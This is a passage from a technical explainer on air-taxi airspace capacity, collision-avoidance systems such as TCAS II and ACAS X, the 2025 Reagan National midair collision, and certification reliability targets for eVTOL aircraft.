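The crossings in Dallas carried only about a tenth of their theoretical maximum, and some carried much less. Cummings and colleagues attribute this to the effects of successive crossings on one another and to the time aircraft spent on landing pads. Multiplying the capacity of one crossing by the number of crossings would greatly overestimate how much traffic a city could hold.

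In Los Angeles, direct flights resulted in 1,329 cancellations. Simple routes between the ten busiest vertiports cut these to 316 but raised the average delay from about two minutes to eleven. Routes with better-designed crossings resulted in 389 cancellations and an average delay of under two minutes. Fixed routes helped here, although they had done badly in Metropolis. Predictable paths were more useful in Los Angeles because traffic was concentrated at a few vertiports and the planner could resolve conflicts only by holding aircraft on the ground.

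In *Exploratory Analysis of the Airspace Throughput and Sensitivities*, Goodrich and Barmore simulated 40,000 flights in three hours between 1,000 vertiports in Northern California to examine how close together aircraft would have to fly. No aircraft took avoiding action. With a separation of one nautical mile, the median flight had six conflicts. At 200 feet, over 90% of flights had one conflict or none. They estimated that if one conflict on a typical flight were acceptable, the separation would have to be about 1,000 to 3,000 feet. They did not assess whether that would be safe.

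### Why the answers differ

| Study | Traffic | Test of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Sunil and colleagues | Up to 4,875 aircraft at once over 5,500 km², 250 m apart | Ranking of designs, with no fixed limit |
| Aarts and colleagues | 259 aircraft at once over 8 km², 50 m apart | Gridlock |
| Cummings and colleagues | About 6,000 requested trips a day in each region | Delays and cancellations |
| Goodrich and Barmore | 40,000 flights in three hours | Conflicts per flight |

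The Delft grid held about 32 aircraft per square kilometre at one height, while Metropolis had at most 0.9 at all heights combined. The separation minimum could explain much of that gap, since reducing it from 250 metres to 50 lets 25 times as many aircraft fit in the same area. The drones in the grid were also slow and could stop, which made smaller distances workable.

The studies also use different criteria for when an airspace is full. Passengers would abandon a service with long delays well before gridlock, and regulators would stop it for losses of separation that the simulations only counted, so none of these figures is a safe capacity for passenger flights.

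Capacity would also vary from day to day. Vascik and colleagues found that flight restrictions during baseball and college football games in Boston could close most of the city centre to air taxis for five and a half hours on as many as 100 days a year.

### How vertiports fill before the sky

Only one aircraft can use a landing pad at a time. Goodrich and Barmore assumed that a pad could handle at most 50 take-offs or landings an hour, but that operators should schedule only 38. If aircraft arrive at random and the time each spends on the pad varies randomly, the average wait in hours is

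$$W = \frac{\lambda}{\mu(\mu-\lambda)},$$

where $\mu$ is the maximum hourly rate and $\lambda$ the scheduled one. With 38 movements an hour the average wait is just under 4 minutes, but with 48 it is 29 minutes. Hovering for even 4 minutes would use about 18% of the battery in the imaginary air taxi described earlier. Most of the waiting would therefore have to happen on the ground before take-off.

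Aircraft also need somewhere to unload, charge and load again. Suppose a vertiport has $p$ pads that each handle $m$ movements an hour, and $s$ parking stands where each aircraft spends $T_s$ hours. Every visit requires a landing and a take-off, so the most arrivals it can accept in an hour is

$$A = \min\left(\frac{pm}{2},\ \frac{s}{T_s}\right).$$

Two pads, each handling 38 movements an hour, could take 38 arrivals and 38 departures. But eight stands could take only 24 arrivals an hour if each aircraft needed 20 minutes on a stand. At the 2.68 passengers per flight that Goodrich and Barmore assumed, that is about 64 people arriving an hour. A third pad would not help, but 13 stands would let the vertiport use both pads fully. If aircraft had to charge on the pads, the vertiport could take only five or six arrivals an hour.

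A single lane in the sky could carry many more. If aircraft flew at 130 knots and 3,000 feet apart, about 260 would pass each hour, enough to supply almost seven of these vertiports even with 13 stands each. Crossings and merges would reduce that flow, and the airspace would be tightest near the pads. In the Northern California simulation, the high-conflict flights examined had most of their conflicts near vertiports.

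The same problem appears across a whole city. Goodrich and Barmore took Uber's projection of 60,000 passenger trips a day around Dallas and calculated that 25 vertiports would need 98 pads in total at peak times. The vertiport at the main airport would need 28 pads and handle about 1,045 movements an hour, or one every three and a half seconds. By comparison, helicopters at the 1999 British Grand Prix averaged 262 take-offs and landings an hour, about 4,200 in all.

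If the Dallas flights lasted 15 minutes each, fewer than 500 aircraft would be in the air at once, about a tenth of the heaviest traffic in Metropolis. Building several smaller vertiports around the airport would spread the load, but passengers would need another ride to the terminal.

Noise could limit a city to fewer flights than its landing pads or airspace could handle. Residents of Phoenix, Boston and other cities have pushed the FAA to reconsider new airliner routes, and air taxis would fly lower and closer to homes.

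### Delivery drones in North Texas

Drone delivery companies in the Dallas area already coordinate their flights without controllers directing each one. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes drones that deliver packages beyond their operators' sight. The operators use shared traffic services to coordinate their plans before take-off. Such services can also monitor whether each drone stays within its agreed space. FAA officials call the Dallas project the first near-term use of this approach.

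In August 2025 the FAA concluded from the project that companies can run many parts of a drone traffic system themselves, and it credited their commitment to a common standard for exchanging data. The project is the best operating evidence that competing companies can share airspace through software, as air-taxi operators would need to do.

The evidence is much weaker on capacity and safety. GAO does not report how many flights or conflicts the system handled, so readers cannot tell from its report how close the system came to a limit. The drones weigh less than 55 pounds, and a company can accept losing one in situations where it could not accept losing an air taxi. Drones can also leave packages at many addresses, while air taxis would converge on a few shared pads with passengers on board and little charge to spare.

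## Can aircraft avoid each other without a pilot's eyes?

Pilots often see other aircraft too late, so sensors and software have a low standard to beat. Airliners already carry a device that does better than pilots' eyes at cruising height. But it stops giving commands near the ground, where personal aircraft would spend much of each trip, and it cannot detect birds or most small drones.

### How late do pilots see other aircraft?

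In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy gave Congress the evidence on see-and-avoid that the agency gathered while investigating a January 2025 collision in Washington. In flight tests, pilots who had no warning mostly did not spot the other aircraft until it was within 1 to 2 nautical miles. Even when two aircraft close at 120 knots in daylight, the chance that a pilot has seen the other one does not reach 85% until 12 seconds before impact.

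FAA guidance allows 12.5 seconds for a pilot to recognise the danger, decide what to do and get the aircraft to respond. A pilot who first sees the other aircraft 12 seconds before a collision is therefore slightly late, and about one pilot in seven would not have seen it by then. Two air taxis closing at 260 knots would cover 0.9 nautical miles in 12.5 seconds, so pilots who first saw each other one nautical mile apart would have almost no time to spare.

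Pilots of fixed-wing aircraft spend only 30% to 35% of their time looking outside, and they look mostly straight ahead. Watching more carefully would help less than one might expect, because an aircraft on a collision course is hard to notice. If two aircraft flying straight at constant speeds are going to collide, the direction from one to the other stays the same as they approach. Each therefore appears at a fixed point in the other's window, while peripheral vision is best at noticing things that move.

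The other aircraft does grow larger, but mostly at the end. If it is $w$ metres wide and closing at $v$ metres a second with $t$ seconds left, its apparent width in radians is about

$$\theta \approx \frac{w}{vt}.$$

An air taxi 12 metres wide, closing at 260 knots, appears about a sixth of a degree wide 30 seconds before a collision. At 10 seconds it appears half a degree wide, about the size of the full moon. At two seconds it appears 2.6 degrees wide, but by then it is too late to turn away.

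### How TCAS II works

The airliner device is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS II. About once a second it sends out radio interrogations, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. A transponder is the same unit that answers air traffic control radar, so TCAS II works with aircraft that have no ADS-B. The delay before each reply gives the distance, and the change in distance gives the closing speed. Dividing the distance $r$ by the closing speed $v$ gives an estimate of the time to closest approach:

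$$T = \frac{r}{v}.$$

TCAS II acts when $T$ falls below a threshold and the two aircraft are close in altitude, or soon will be. It first gives a traffic advisory, which warns the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it gives a resolution advisory, which commands a climb or descent. Two aircraft on nearly parallel paths can drift dangerously close while $T$ stays above the threshold, so TCAS II also acts when the distance between aircraft becomes too small.

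The thresholds lengthen with height, because aircraft fly faster higher up and the sky is less crowded:

| Height | Traffic warning | Command to climb or descend |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1,000 feet | 20 seconds | None |
| About 1,000 to 2,350 feet | 25 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 2,350 to 5,000 feet | 30 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 5,000 to 10,000 feet | 40 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 20,000 to 42,000 feet | 48 seconds | 35 seconds |

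TCAS II commands only vertical manoeuvres because its antenna measures direction too roughly to choose a safe turn. If both aircraft have it, they exchange their choices by radio so that one climbs while the other descends. If both choose the same vertical direction at the same moment, a fixed rule based on their identity codes makes one of them reverse.

Fifteen seconds is enough for a modest change of height. Suppose the crew takes $\tau$ seconds to react and then accelerates at $a$ to a vertical speed $u$. With $t$ seconds available, the aircraft moves

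$$h = u\left(t - \tau - \frac{u}{2a}\right).$$

The system assumes that a pilot reacts in five seconds, then accelerates at a quarter of gravity to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute. At that rate, an aircraft climbs or descends about 210 feet in 15 seconds, so two aircraft moving in opposite directions gain about 420 feet of separation. If software reacted in one second instead, each aircraft would move another 100 feet in the same time. Some Airbus autopilots can already follow the system's climb and descent commands automatically.

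Coordination between two aircraft's collision-avoidance systems fails if a crew disobeys its system's command. In July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS II commanded the Russian crew to climb, but a controller had told them to descend, and they did. The cargo crew were also descending, as their own TCAS II had commanded, and the collision killed 71 people. Airlines now train crews to follow TCAS II even when a controller contradicts it. A pilotless aircraft would need software that likewise puts collision-avoidance commands ahead of a controller's instructions.

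### Why the commands stop near the ground

A descending airliner gets no climb or descend commands below 900 feet above the ground, and a climbing one gets none until 1,100 feet. Commands to descend stop somewhat higher, because following them could take an aircraft into the ground. The spoken traffic warning stops at 400 feet on the way down.

The other reason for the limit is to avoid needless alerts. Aircraft near an airport often converge briefly in normal traffic, and TCAS II cannot detect that one is about to turn onto its approach. A false command at 500 feet could make a crew abandon a safe landing and climb into other traffic. Homendy explains that the designers set the limit to suit the technology they had, so that crews would get useful alerts without too many false ones.

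An air taxi cruising at 1,500 feet would be above the limit, but it would cross it on every climb and descent, so it would have no protection near a vertiport, where traffic would be most crowded. TCAS II would also react too early for the close spacing that air-taxi companies want. At 260 knots, a 15-second threshold is about two kilometres, so two air taxis in opposite lanes 500 metres apart could set off commands even though neither was in danger.

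Crowding is also a problem because all TCAS II units share the same radio frequencies. The system's designers planned for about 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, but the earlier example of 100 aircraft over a 30-kilometre square has nearly 0.4.

### The collision near Reagan National

On 29 January 2025, at about 8:48 p.m., an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with American Airlines Flight 5342 half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington. The airliner, a CRJ700 regional jet, was arriving from Wichita. All 64 people on the airliner and all three on the helicopter died.

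The helicopter was flying south along Route 4, which followed the east bank of the Potomac River and had a maximum altitude of 200 feet. The airliner had been lined up for runway 1 when the controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead. To do that, it had to swing east and then turn back across the river, over the helicopter route. A helicopter at 200 feet above the shoreline would have passed about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal descent path, and the gap would have been even smaller if the helicopter strayed over the water.

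Permitted errors could eliminate that gap. The helicopter's altimeter could be wrong by more than 100 feet and still meet its specifications, and both Army and FAA standards let pilots stray 100 feet from their altitude. The crew probably saw a reading about 100 feet too low and thought they were under the limit, but the aircraft collided at about 278 feet. Investigators checked 523 helicopter flights along this part of the route and found that 260 had exceeded the maximum height at some point.

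The FAA had never designed the routes to keep traffic clear of airliners. Some Army pilots believed the route's height limits did this, and the chart carried no warning. NASA's planned air-taxi corridors around Dallas would leave far more room than the route did.

#### Two minutes of visual separation

Controllers at the airport relied on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing another aircraft and takes responsibility for staying clear of it, with no minimum distance. Without it, the rules would have required the helicopter and the airliner to stay 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically, and controllers would often have had to hold helicopters or send airliners around.

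About two minutes before the collision, with the aircraft 6.5 nautical miles apart, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. The instructor replied almost immediately that he could see it, and asked for visual separation. The NTSB concluded that he had probably spotted the wrong aircraft. Several airliners were approaching in the dark, and from the helicopter they looked like a cluster of lights. Radio interference had blocked the word "circling" from the controller's message, and only 5% to 7% of arrivals from the south used runway 33.

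The controller was handling both airliners and helicopters, 12 aircraft by the last 90 seconds before impact. About 20 seconds before impact, after an automatic conflict alert, he asked whether the helicopter crew had the jet in sight and told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the instruction. The instructor again said he could see the traffic, and shortly afterwards asked the pilot to move left, probably to keep clear of the aircraft he had in mind.

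Controllers heard such alerts often. Homendy cites research estimating that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts are a nuisance, and that controllers took no action on 44% of those near airports. Frequent nuisance alerts make the valid ones much less useful.

#### The missing command

The airliner's TCAS II gave its traffic warning 19 seconds before the collision, when the helicopter was 1.05 nautical miles away. The aircraft were closing at an average of about 197 knots, so the 20-second threshold worked as designed. But the airliner was descending through about 450 feet, too low for the system to command a climb. Its pilots had orders not to manoeuvre on a traffic warning alone, and the final turn took nearly all their attention. They reacted about one second before impact.

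Many pilots at the same airline did not know the height below which TCAS II stops giving commands. A pilotless aircraft would have that height in its software, but it would still need another way to avoid collisions below that height.

The helicopter was not broadcasting ADS-B because someone had set up its transponder incorrectly. This did not affect the alerts, because radar and TCAS II could still track the helicopter through the transponder's replies, and the airliner had no ADS-B In to receive a broadcast. The helicopter's crew carried tablets that could have shown them the airliner 48 seconds before the collision, but they were probably too busy to look down, and the tablets' sound did not reach their helmets.

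#### The safety board's findings

On 27 January 2026 the NTSB approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations on the collision between a PSA Airlines jet and a military helicopter over the Potomac River in Washington (*Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026). The first cause listed in its *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* is the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach. The board also blamed the air traffic system for relying too heavily on visual separation, and the helicopter crew for failing to apply it effectively.

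Records show that helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 came within 500 feet of airliners 348 times between January 2018 and February 2025. The FAA had access to these records but did not use them to track close encounters on those routes. It removed the relevant stretch of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025.

A pilotless aircraft could not accept visual separation unless regulators let its sensors replace a pilot's eyes. Without that approval, controllers would have to apply the full separation distances, and airspace that seems to have room for more helicopters today would hold far fewer pilotless air taxis.

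### Where do the ADS-B In bills stand?

The NTSB simulated a system on the airliner that used ADS-B In to give spoken alerts. The first alert would have come 59 seconds before the collision and the second at 35 seconds, each with the helicopter's direction and distance. TCAS II gave only a "Traffic, traffic" alert, 19 seconds before the collision. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position, so the airliner would have needed to get it from another source, such as the ground stations that rebroadcast radar tracks to aircraft with ADS-B In.

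The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, and the House passed a rival bill, the ALERT Act, in April 2026. Negotiators agreed on a final text on 7 December 2026. Walsh (2026) reports in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* that the text would require any aircraft that must have ADS-B Out to also have working ADS-B In by the end of 2031. Congress had not yet voted on the text, which leaders expected to add to a larger year-end package.

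The agreement would also stop military aircraft from switching off their broadcasts on routine and training flights. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) presents this as closing a loophole. The agreement would require the FAA to review helicopter routes nationwide, including how they fit with drones and powered-lift aircraft, the category that covers most air taxis.

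Such a law would help most around large cities, because ADS-B Out is already compulsory within 30 nautical miles of the busiest airports, from the ground up to 10,000 feet. Some aircraft without an electrical system are exempt. Elsewhere, a low-flying crop duster or small helicopter may legally broadcast nothing. The law would also do little about small drones, which the FAA generally forbids from transmitting ADS-B. The alerts are designed for pilots, so a pilotless aircraft would still need software to choose the manoeuvre.

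### ACAS X: working out the answers in advance

TCAS II follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Its successor family, ACAS X, uses a table that a computer calculates in advance. Engineers describe an encounter by a few numbers, such as the difference in height, each aircraft's vertical speed and the time until they meet. They then estimate how each situation is likely to change over the next second and assign a penalty to each bad outcome. The penalty is small for an alert, somewhat larger for reversing an earlier command, and much larger for a near collision.

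For a situation $s$ and an action $a$, such as "climb" or "do nothing", the table stores the expected total cost:

$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Here $c$ is the immediate cost, and $P$ is the probability that the encounter moves to situation $s'$ a second later. The last term assumes the system will then take the best action available. The computer works backwards from the moment the aircraft meet, so the table includes the value of waiting a second for better information.

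In flight, the system never knows the situation exactly. It uses its sensors to assign a probability $b(s)$ to each possible situation, and picks the action with the lowest average cost:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a).$$

Suppose the system assigns a penalty of 1,000 to a near collision and 1 to an alert. If an alert would cut the chance of a near collision from 0.05% to 0.01%, the average penalty is 0.5 without the alert and 1.1 with it, so the system issues no alert. If the alert would cut the chance from 1% to 0.1%, the average penalty is 10 without it and 2 with it, so the system issues one. Engineers can make the system alert more or less readily by changing the penalties and recalculating the table. But the table is reliable only if the model of how aircraft move is accurate, and a model built on airliners would fit a hovering eVTOL badly.

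#### Four versions

RTCA, a US body that writes aviation equipment standards, has handled each version separately:

| Version | Aircraft | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Airliners | Published in 2018 |
| ACAS Xu | Large drones | Published in 2020 |
| ACAS sXu | Drones under 55 pounds | Published in December 2022 |
| ACAS Xr | Helicopters | Still unpublished in January 2026 |

ACAS Xa commands climbs and descents, as TCAS II does, and can also use ADS-B. The two drone versions can also command turns and use data from other sensors. The NTSB wants the FAA to require the appropriate version of ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that must currently carry TCAS. It also asked RTCA to finish the standard for the helicopter version, and the FAA to then require that version on helicopters around the busiest airports.

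A published standard defines what manufacturers should build, but does not put the equipment into service. FAA officials told GAO that adapting ACAS for drones flown beyond their operators' sight was at an early stage. None of the four versions is made for a pilotless air taxi. Such an aircraft would move like a helicopter near a vertiport but need to respond automatically like a large drone, so its developers might have to combine parts of ACAS Xr and ACAS Xu.

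### How much risk do these systems remove?

Engineers compare collision avoidance systems by their risk ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{collision risk with the system}}{\text{collision risk without it}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the system makes no difference, and 0.1 means that it removes 90% of the risk. The numerator includes collisions that the system fails to prevent and any that it causes, for example by making an aircraft climb into one that would have passed above it. Studies usually count near mid-air collisions, because actual collisions are too rare even in simulation.

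European studies put the ratio for TCAS II at about 0.2 when crews follow its commands. ASTM International's standard for small drones allows up to 0.18 against aircraft that broadcast their positions and 0.30 against those that do not.

The NTSB tested ACAS X on the Reagan National collision. Standard ACAS Xa would have warned the airliner's crew about eight seconds earlier than TCAS II did, but it has the same height limits, so it would have given no command. Changing it to allow commands down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than 90%. With ACAS Xr on the helicopter and no change to the airliner, the risk fell by more than half.

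These results come from a single encounter known to end in a collision, so they don't account for the false commands that a 300-foot limit might cause during thousands of ordinary landings. The board therefore asked the FAA to study whether it could safely lower the heights for warnings and commands, and to require the change only if the study supports it.

Flight tests can show that the sensors, software and controls work together in flight. In late 2014, for example, NASA flew its Ikhana drone, a version of the Predator B, against other aircraft in planned encounters, and an early ACAS Xu steered it clear automatically. But such tests cannot measure a risk ratio, because nobody would stage hundreds of encounters that are likely to end in a collision. Engineers instead simulate very large numbers of encounters based on recorded traffic. Those recordings come from today's pilots and aircraft,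 so a ratio calculated from them may not hold over a city full of air taxis.

Even a system with a good ratio depends on other layers to prevent most collisions. In the earlier example of 100 aircraft flying at random, all the defences together could let through no more than about one in 5 million of the collisions that would otherwise happen. A system with a ratio of 0.1 reduces collisions by a factor of ten, so planning before take-off and separation in flight would have to stop all but one in 500,000.

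### Choosing a way out with imperfect positions

The same uncertainty affects software that keeps aircraft apart before a collision is imminent. Rahman and colleagues compared two methods for keeping drones apart without a central controller, using the positions the drones broadcast. Both methods predict how close two drones will pass if neither changes course.

The velocity obstacle method identifies all the velocities that would lead to a loss of separation, then makes the smallest change needed to avoid them. The modified voltage potential method steers each drone away from where the other will be at closest approach. With perfect information, the two methods often produce nearly the same manoeuvre.

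With realistic errors, the second method prevented more losses of separation and left more room between the drones. The smallest possible change leaves almost no margin, so a small position error can make the drone switch sides halfway through the maneuver. The difference was greatest when the drones were closing slowly, as they would when merging into one lane. An air taxi designed to make the smallest possible turn to save battery power would lose some of this protection.

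### Aircraft and birds that do not broadcast

An aircraft that fails to detect some of the traffic cannot have a low risk ratio, however well it avoids the rest. Suppose a system prevents 99% of collisions with aircraft it detects, but 10% of the collision risk comes from aircraft it never detects. Its ratio is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01$, or about 0.11. Perfect avoidance software would only reduce that to 0.10. The case for broadcasting is therefore weakest in mixed traffic, where some aircraft don't broadcast.

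Non-cooperative traffic does not answer a radio call either, so the air taxi has to do all the avoiding. If it turns with sideways acceleration $a$ after a delay $\tau$ and wants to pass a distance $m$ away, it must start at about

$$D = v\left(\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2m}{a}}\right).$$

At a closing speed of 260 knots, an aircraft that turns after a three-second delay at 30 degrees of bank must detect the other aircraft about 1.4 kilometres away to pass 500 feet from it. If the sensor needs another five seconds to confirm the detection, the distance rises to about two kilometres. Manufacturers of sensors light enough for drones have advertised detection ranges of roughly one to three kilometres for a light aircraft. Those ranges could be enough in good conditions, but with little margin.

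Each kind of sensor fails in different conditions:

- **Radar** measures distance directly and works at night. The strength of the echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the range takes 16 times the power from the same antenna. At low altitude, echoes from buildings and traffic can also hide an aircraft.
- **Cameras** are light and can cover every direction. They struggle with cloud and with telling aircraft from birds, and an aircraft on a collision course stays almost still in the picture, as it does in a pilot's window.
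- **Microphones** can recognise the sound of a particular propeller, but wind and road traffic drown it out. Sound also takes about nine seconds to travel three kilometres, in which time an aircraft at 130 knots moves almost 600 metres.

GAO's interviewees said that microphones work best in quiet, remote places, which rules out most cities. An air taxi's own rotors would add to the noise. Operators can instead put radars on the ground, where weight matters less, but each radar covers a limited area and is hard to move. Ground radar therefore suits a fixed air-taxi route better than a private owner who wants to fly anywhere.

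#### False alarms

Detecting aircraft at longer range usually means more false alarms, because the software has to react to fainter signs. A camera system that checks ten pictures a second and wrongly reports an aircraft in one picture out of 10,000 would raise 3.6 false alarms an hour. Requiring the same object to appear in several pictures in a row removes most random errors but delays the warning. It helps less with a bird or a distant crane, which the software may mistake for an aircraft again and again.

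A pilot can check a false alarm by eye and ignore it, but a pilotless aircraft may turn in response. An unnecessary turn wastes energy, unsettles the passengers and, in heavy traffic, can start a chain of new conflicts. A designer can require two kinds of sensor to agree before the aircraft turns, which reduces false alarms but misses any aircraft that only one sensor detects. Letting either sensor trigger a turn misses fewer aircraft but causes more false alarms.

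Pilots' groups told GAO that drones should combine ADS-B In with a camera, microphones or radar to detect aircraft that do not broadcast as well as those that do. FAA officials noted that the second sensor would still work if someone jammed or faked satellite navigation signals. Drone companies replied that extra equipment makes a drone heavier and so more dangerous if it hits something. That objection is weak for an air taxi, which can carry several sensors and has passengers to protect. By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for drone flights beyond the operator's sight, but most relied on ADS-B In to detect other aircraft, so this record is weak evidence that software can avoid traffic that does not broadcast.

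### Drones that receive but do not transmit

In February 2026 GAO reported that drones and other aircraft have no two-way link for avoiding each other. A drone with ADS-B In can receive a helicopter's position, but it is generally not allowed to transmit its own, so the helicopter's equipment cannot detect it. Two drones cannot detect each other through ADS-B either. Drones broadcast an identification signal over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, but it was meant for police, and its range varies greatly between devices.

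One-way information makes both detection and avoidance harder. When two aircraft have TCAS II, their systems coordinate which one climbs, but a drone can only predict what the helicopter's pilot will do. If the pilot spots the drone late and turns the same way as the drone, the two may remain on a collision course. Regulators have to settle the separate dispute over which aircraft must give way.

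Existing US rules would give a pilotless air taxi more freedom than a small drone to transmit ADS-B. It could do so if it flew on a flight plan and its operator stayed in contact with air traffic control, or if the FAA gave permission. A few air taxis could therefore join the present system, but thousands could overload the frequency, just as small drones could.

The FAA told GAO that the solution is a new technology through which all aircraft could share their positions. Candidates include mobile phone networks and direct links between aircraft. GAO found that the FAA had set no specific actions or technical milestones for achieving this and recommended that it do so. The Department of Transportation agreed. The FAA's wider plan for the future airspace is due by May 2027. In its planning documents, the agency expects the first parts to be working by about 2035, so a company that wants to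 launch dense pilotless traffic sooner would have to build its own link and persuade its competitors to use it.

Sharing positions would still not make very close spacing safe. In September 2025, two eVTOLs from XPeng AeroHT, the flying-car arm of the Chinese carmaker XPeng, collided in Changchun while rehearsing a formation flight for an air show. One caught fire as it landed. The company said the aircraft had been too close together. They were flying a display that the company had planned, so neither was an unknown aircraft that the other had failed to detect. However, formation flying is far tighter than normal traffic, so the accident is weak evidence of how often air taxis would collide.

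## How reliable must the aircraft be, and how could anyone show it?

An aircraft that avoids all other traffic can still crash if a battery, a sensor or a line of code fails. Airliner designers aim for each possible equipment failure to cause a catastrophe no more than once per billion flight hours, and European regulators apply the same target to air taxis. No flight-test programme could show that an aircraft meets this target, so regulators also have to judge how engineers designed and checked the aircraft.

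### Where one in a billion comes from

The target began as a rough calculation. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European advisory text for airliners, starts from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. It attributes about 10% of these to faults in the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, engineers then assumed that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and divided the allowance equally among them:

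$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour.}$$

The federation starts from a higher accident rate, about four per million hours, and presents the target as an improvement on the past. The 10% and the 100 are round numbers, and nobody derived either from eVTOLs.

A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as losing all pitch control, that several faults could cause. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the current US guidance for airliners, engineers should consider the phase of flight, the weather and outside events when assessing one. Milder conditions are allowed to occur more often than catastrophic ones, with about one per 100,000 hours allowed for a condition that would mainly add to the crew's workload. A catastrophic condition must also never result from a single failure, however unlikely.

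Engineers usually calculate the hourly figure by dividing the probability of the condition on a typical flight by the length of that flight. This makes the target harder to meet on short trips. An air taxi on ten-minute flights lands 12 times as often per flight hour as an airliner on two-hour flights. If a fault can cause a crash only during landing, the air taxi's chance of such a crash on each landing must be one-twelfth of the airliner's to meet the same hourly target.

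Hidden faults can also push the failure rate well above the target. Suppose a main computer and its backup each fail once per 100,000 hours, and either can fly the aircraft alone. If the aircraft tests both before every one-hour flight, the chance of losing both on a flight is about one in 10 billion. If it tests the backup only every 1,000 hours, the backup has on average a 0.5% chance of having already failed when the main computer fails. The aircraft would then lose both about once per 20 million hours, which is 50 times the target rate.

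The target covers only equipment failures, so it leaves out most of the accidents in the original estimate, including many caused by pilot error. On an autonomous aircraft, software makes the pilot's decisions, so a bad decision counts as an equipment failure. Its designers therefore have to keep the combined risk from many more hazards within the same limit. They also can't rely on a pilot to respond to failures, as airliner designers can. The FAA's guidance asks manufacturers to document how quickly they expect pilots to respond, as Congress required in 2020 after the 737 MAX crashes.

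### Which small aircraft must meet the target?

In Europe, the required reliability depends mainly on where and why the aircraft flies. *Europe Sets High Safety Bar For UAM With eVTOL Certification Rules* (2019) describes the two categories that EASA created for vertical take-off aircraft with up to nine passengers. The Enhanced category covers commercial passenger flights and flights over urban areas, and has the same one-in-a-billion target as airliners. The Basic category covers personal and rural use, and EASA relaxes its target to one per 100 million hours for aircraft with two to six passengers and one per 10 million hours for those with one passenger or none.

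A commuter who wanted to fly a private two-seater over a city would therefore need an Enhanced aircraft. According to an industry safety analysis listed on the engineering standards sales site GlobalSpec, EASA's first version of the rules for that category made no provision for remote piloting and so assumed a crew on board.

In FAA guidance, the limit for conventional light aeroplanes ranges from one catastrophic failure per million hours for the simplest single-engine types to one per billion for small commuter airliners. The FAA derived the one-per-million figure in a similar way. It started with an accident rate of about one per 10,000 hours in poor visibility, attributed 10% of those accidents to systems, and divided that share among ten failure conditions. An industry standard also gives designers of aircraft with up to six passengers a simplified way to assess safety, according to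 Lectromec, an aircraft wiring specialist.

The FAA approves eVTOLs as a special class. Its guidance for powered-lift aircraft, *AC 21.17-4*, refers to a separate policy on a "safety continuum", in which requirements are stricter where more people are at risk. Lenient standards can make sense for light aeroplanes, because pilots' errors cause most of their accidents and expensive approval can discourage owners from fitting better equipment. This reasoning does not apply to a large fleet that flies itself.

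### What a large fleet does to the numbers

If 100,000 personal aircraft each flew 1,000 hours a year, they would fly 100 million hours, comparable to the yearly total for the world's airline jets.

| Fatal accident rate | Accidents per year | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| One per 100,000 hours | 1,000 | 9 hours |
| One per million hours | 100 | 4 days |
| One per 10 million hours | 10 | 5 weeks |
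| One per billion hours | 0.1 | 10 years |

US general aviation, which is mostly private and business flying, has long had roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours, although the rate has been slightly lower in recent years. A personal fleet of this size with that record would have nearly three fatal accidents a day.

The one-in-a-billion row applies to a single failure condition. If each aircraft had 100 such conditions and each only just met the target, equipment failures would cause ten fatal accidents a year across the fleet. If each aircraft had ten conditions that only just met the FAA's figure for the simplest light aeroplanes, equipment failures would cause 1,000 fatal accidents a year.

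Ten crashes a year would still compare well with driving. At an average of 120 miles an hour, the fleet would cover 12 billion miles. US road traffic kills about 1.2 people per 100 million vehicle miles, which would be about 140 people over that distance. Ten crashes that each killed three people would cause 30 deaths, while 1,000 such crashes would cause 3,000. Personal aircraft could therefore be less safe than airliners and still be safer than cars, but they would have to be safer than today's private flying.

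A small fleet's good safety record is weak evidence that a large fleet would be safe. A hundred aircraft would fly 100,000 hours a year, so a fault that causes one crash per 10 million hours would cause an average of one crash a century. In the full fleet, the same fault would cause ten crashes a year.

### Why testing cannot prove such rates

Suppose an aircraft fails at a constant average rate $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that it flies $T$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below $\lambda$, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that an aircraft with that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it:

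$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

Showing a failure rate below one per billion hours takes about 3 billion flight hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. A major software update would restart the count, unless engineers could show that it did not affect the result.

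In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined several ways to shorten the test and found that none was enough. Software doesn't wear out, so it is either right or wrong for a given input. But inputs arrive unpredictably in flight, so errors still appear at random times and can be described by a rate.

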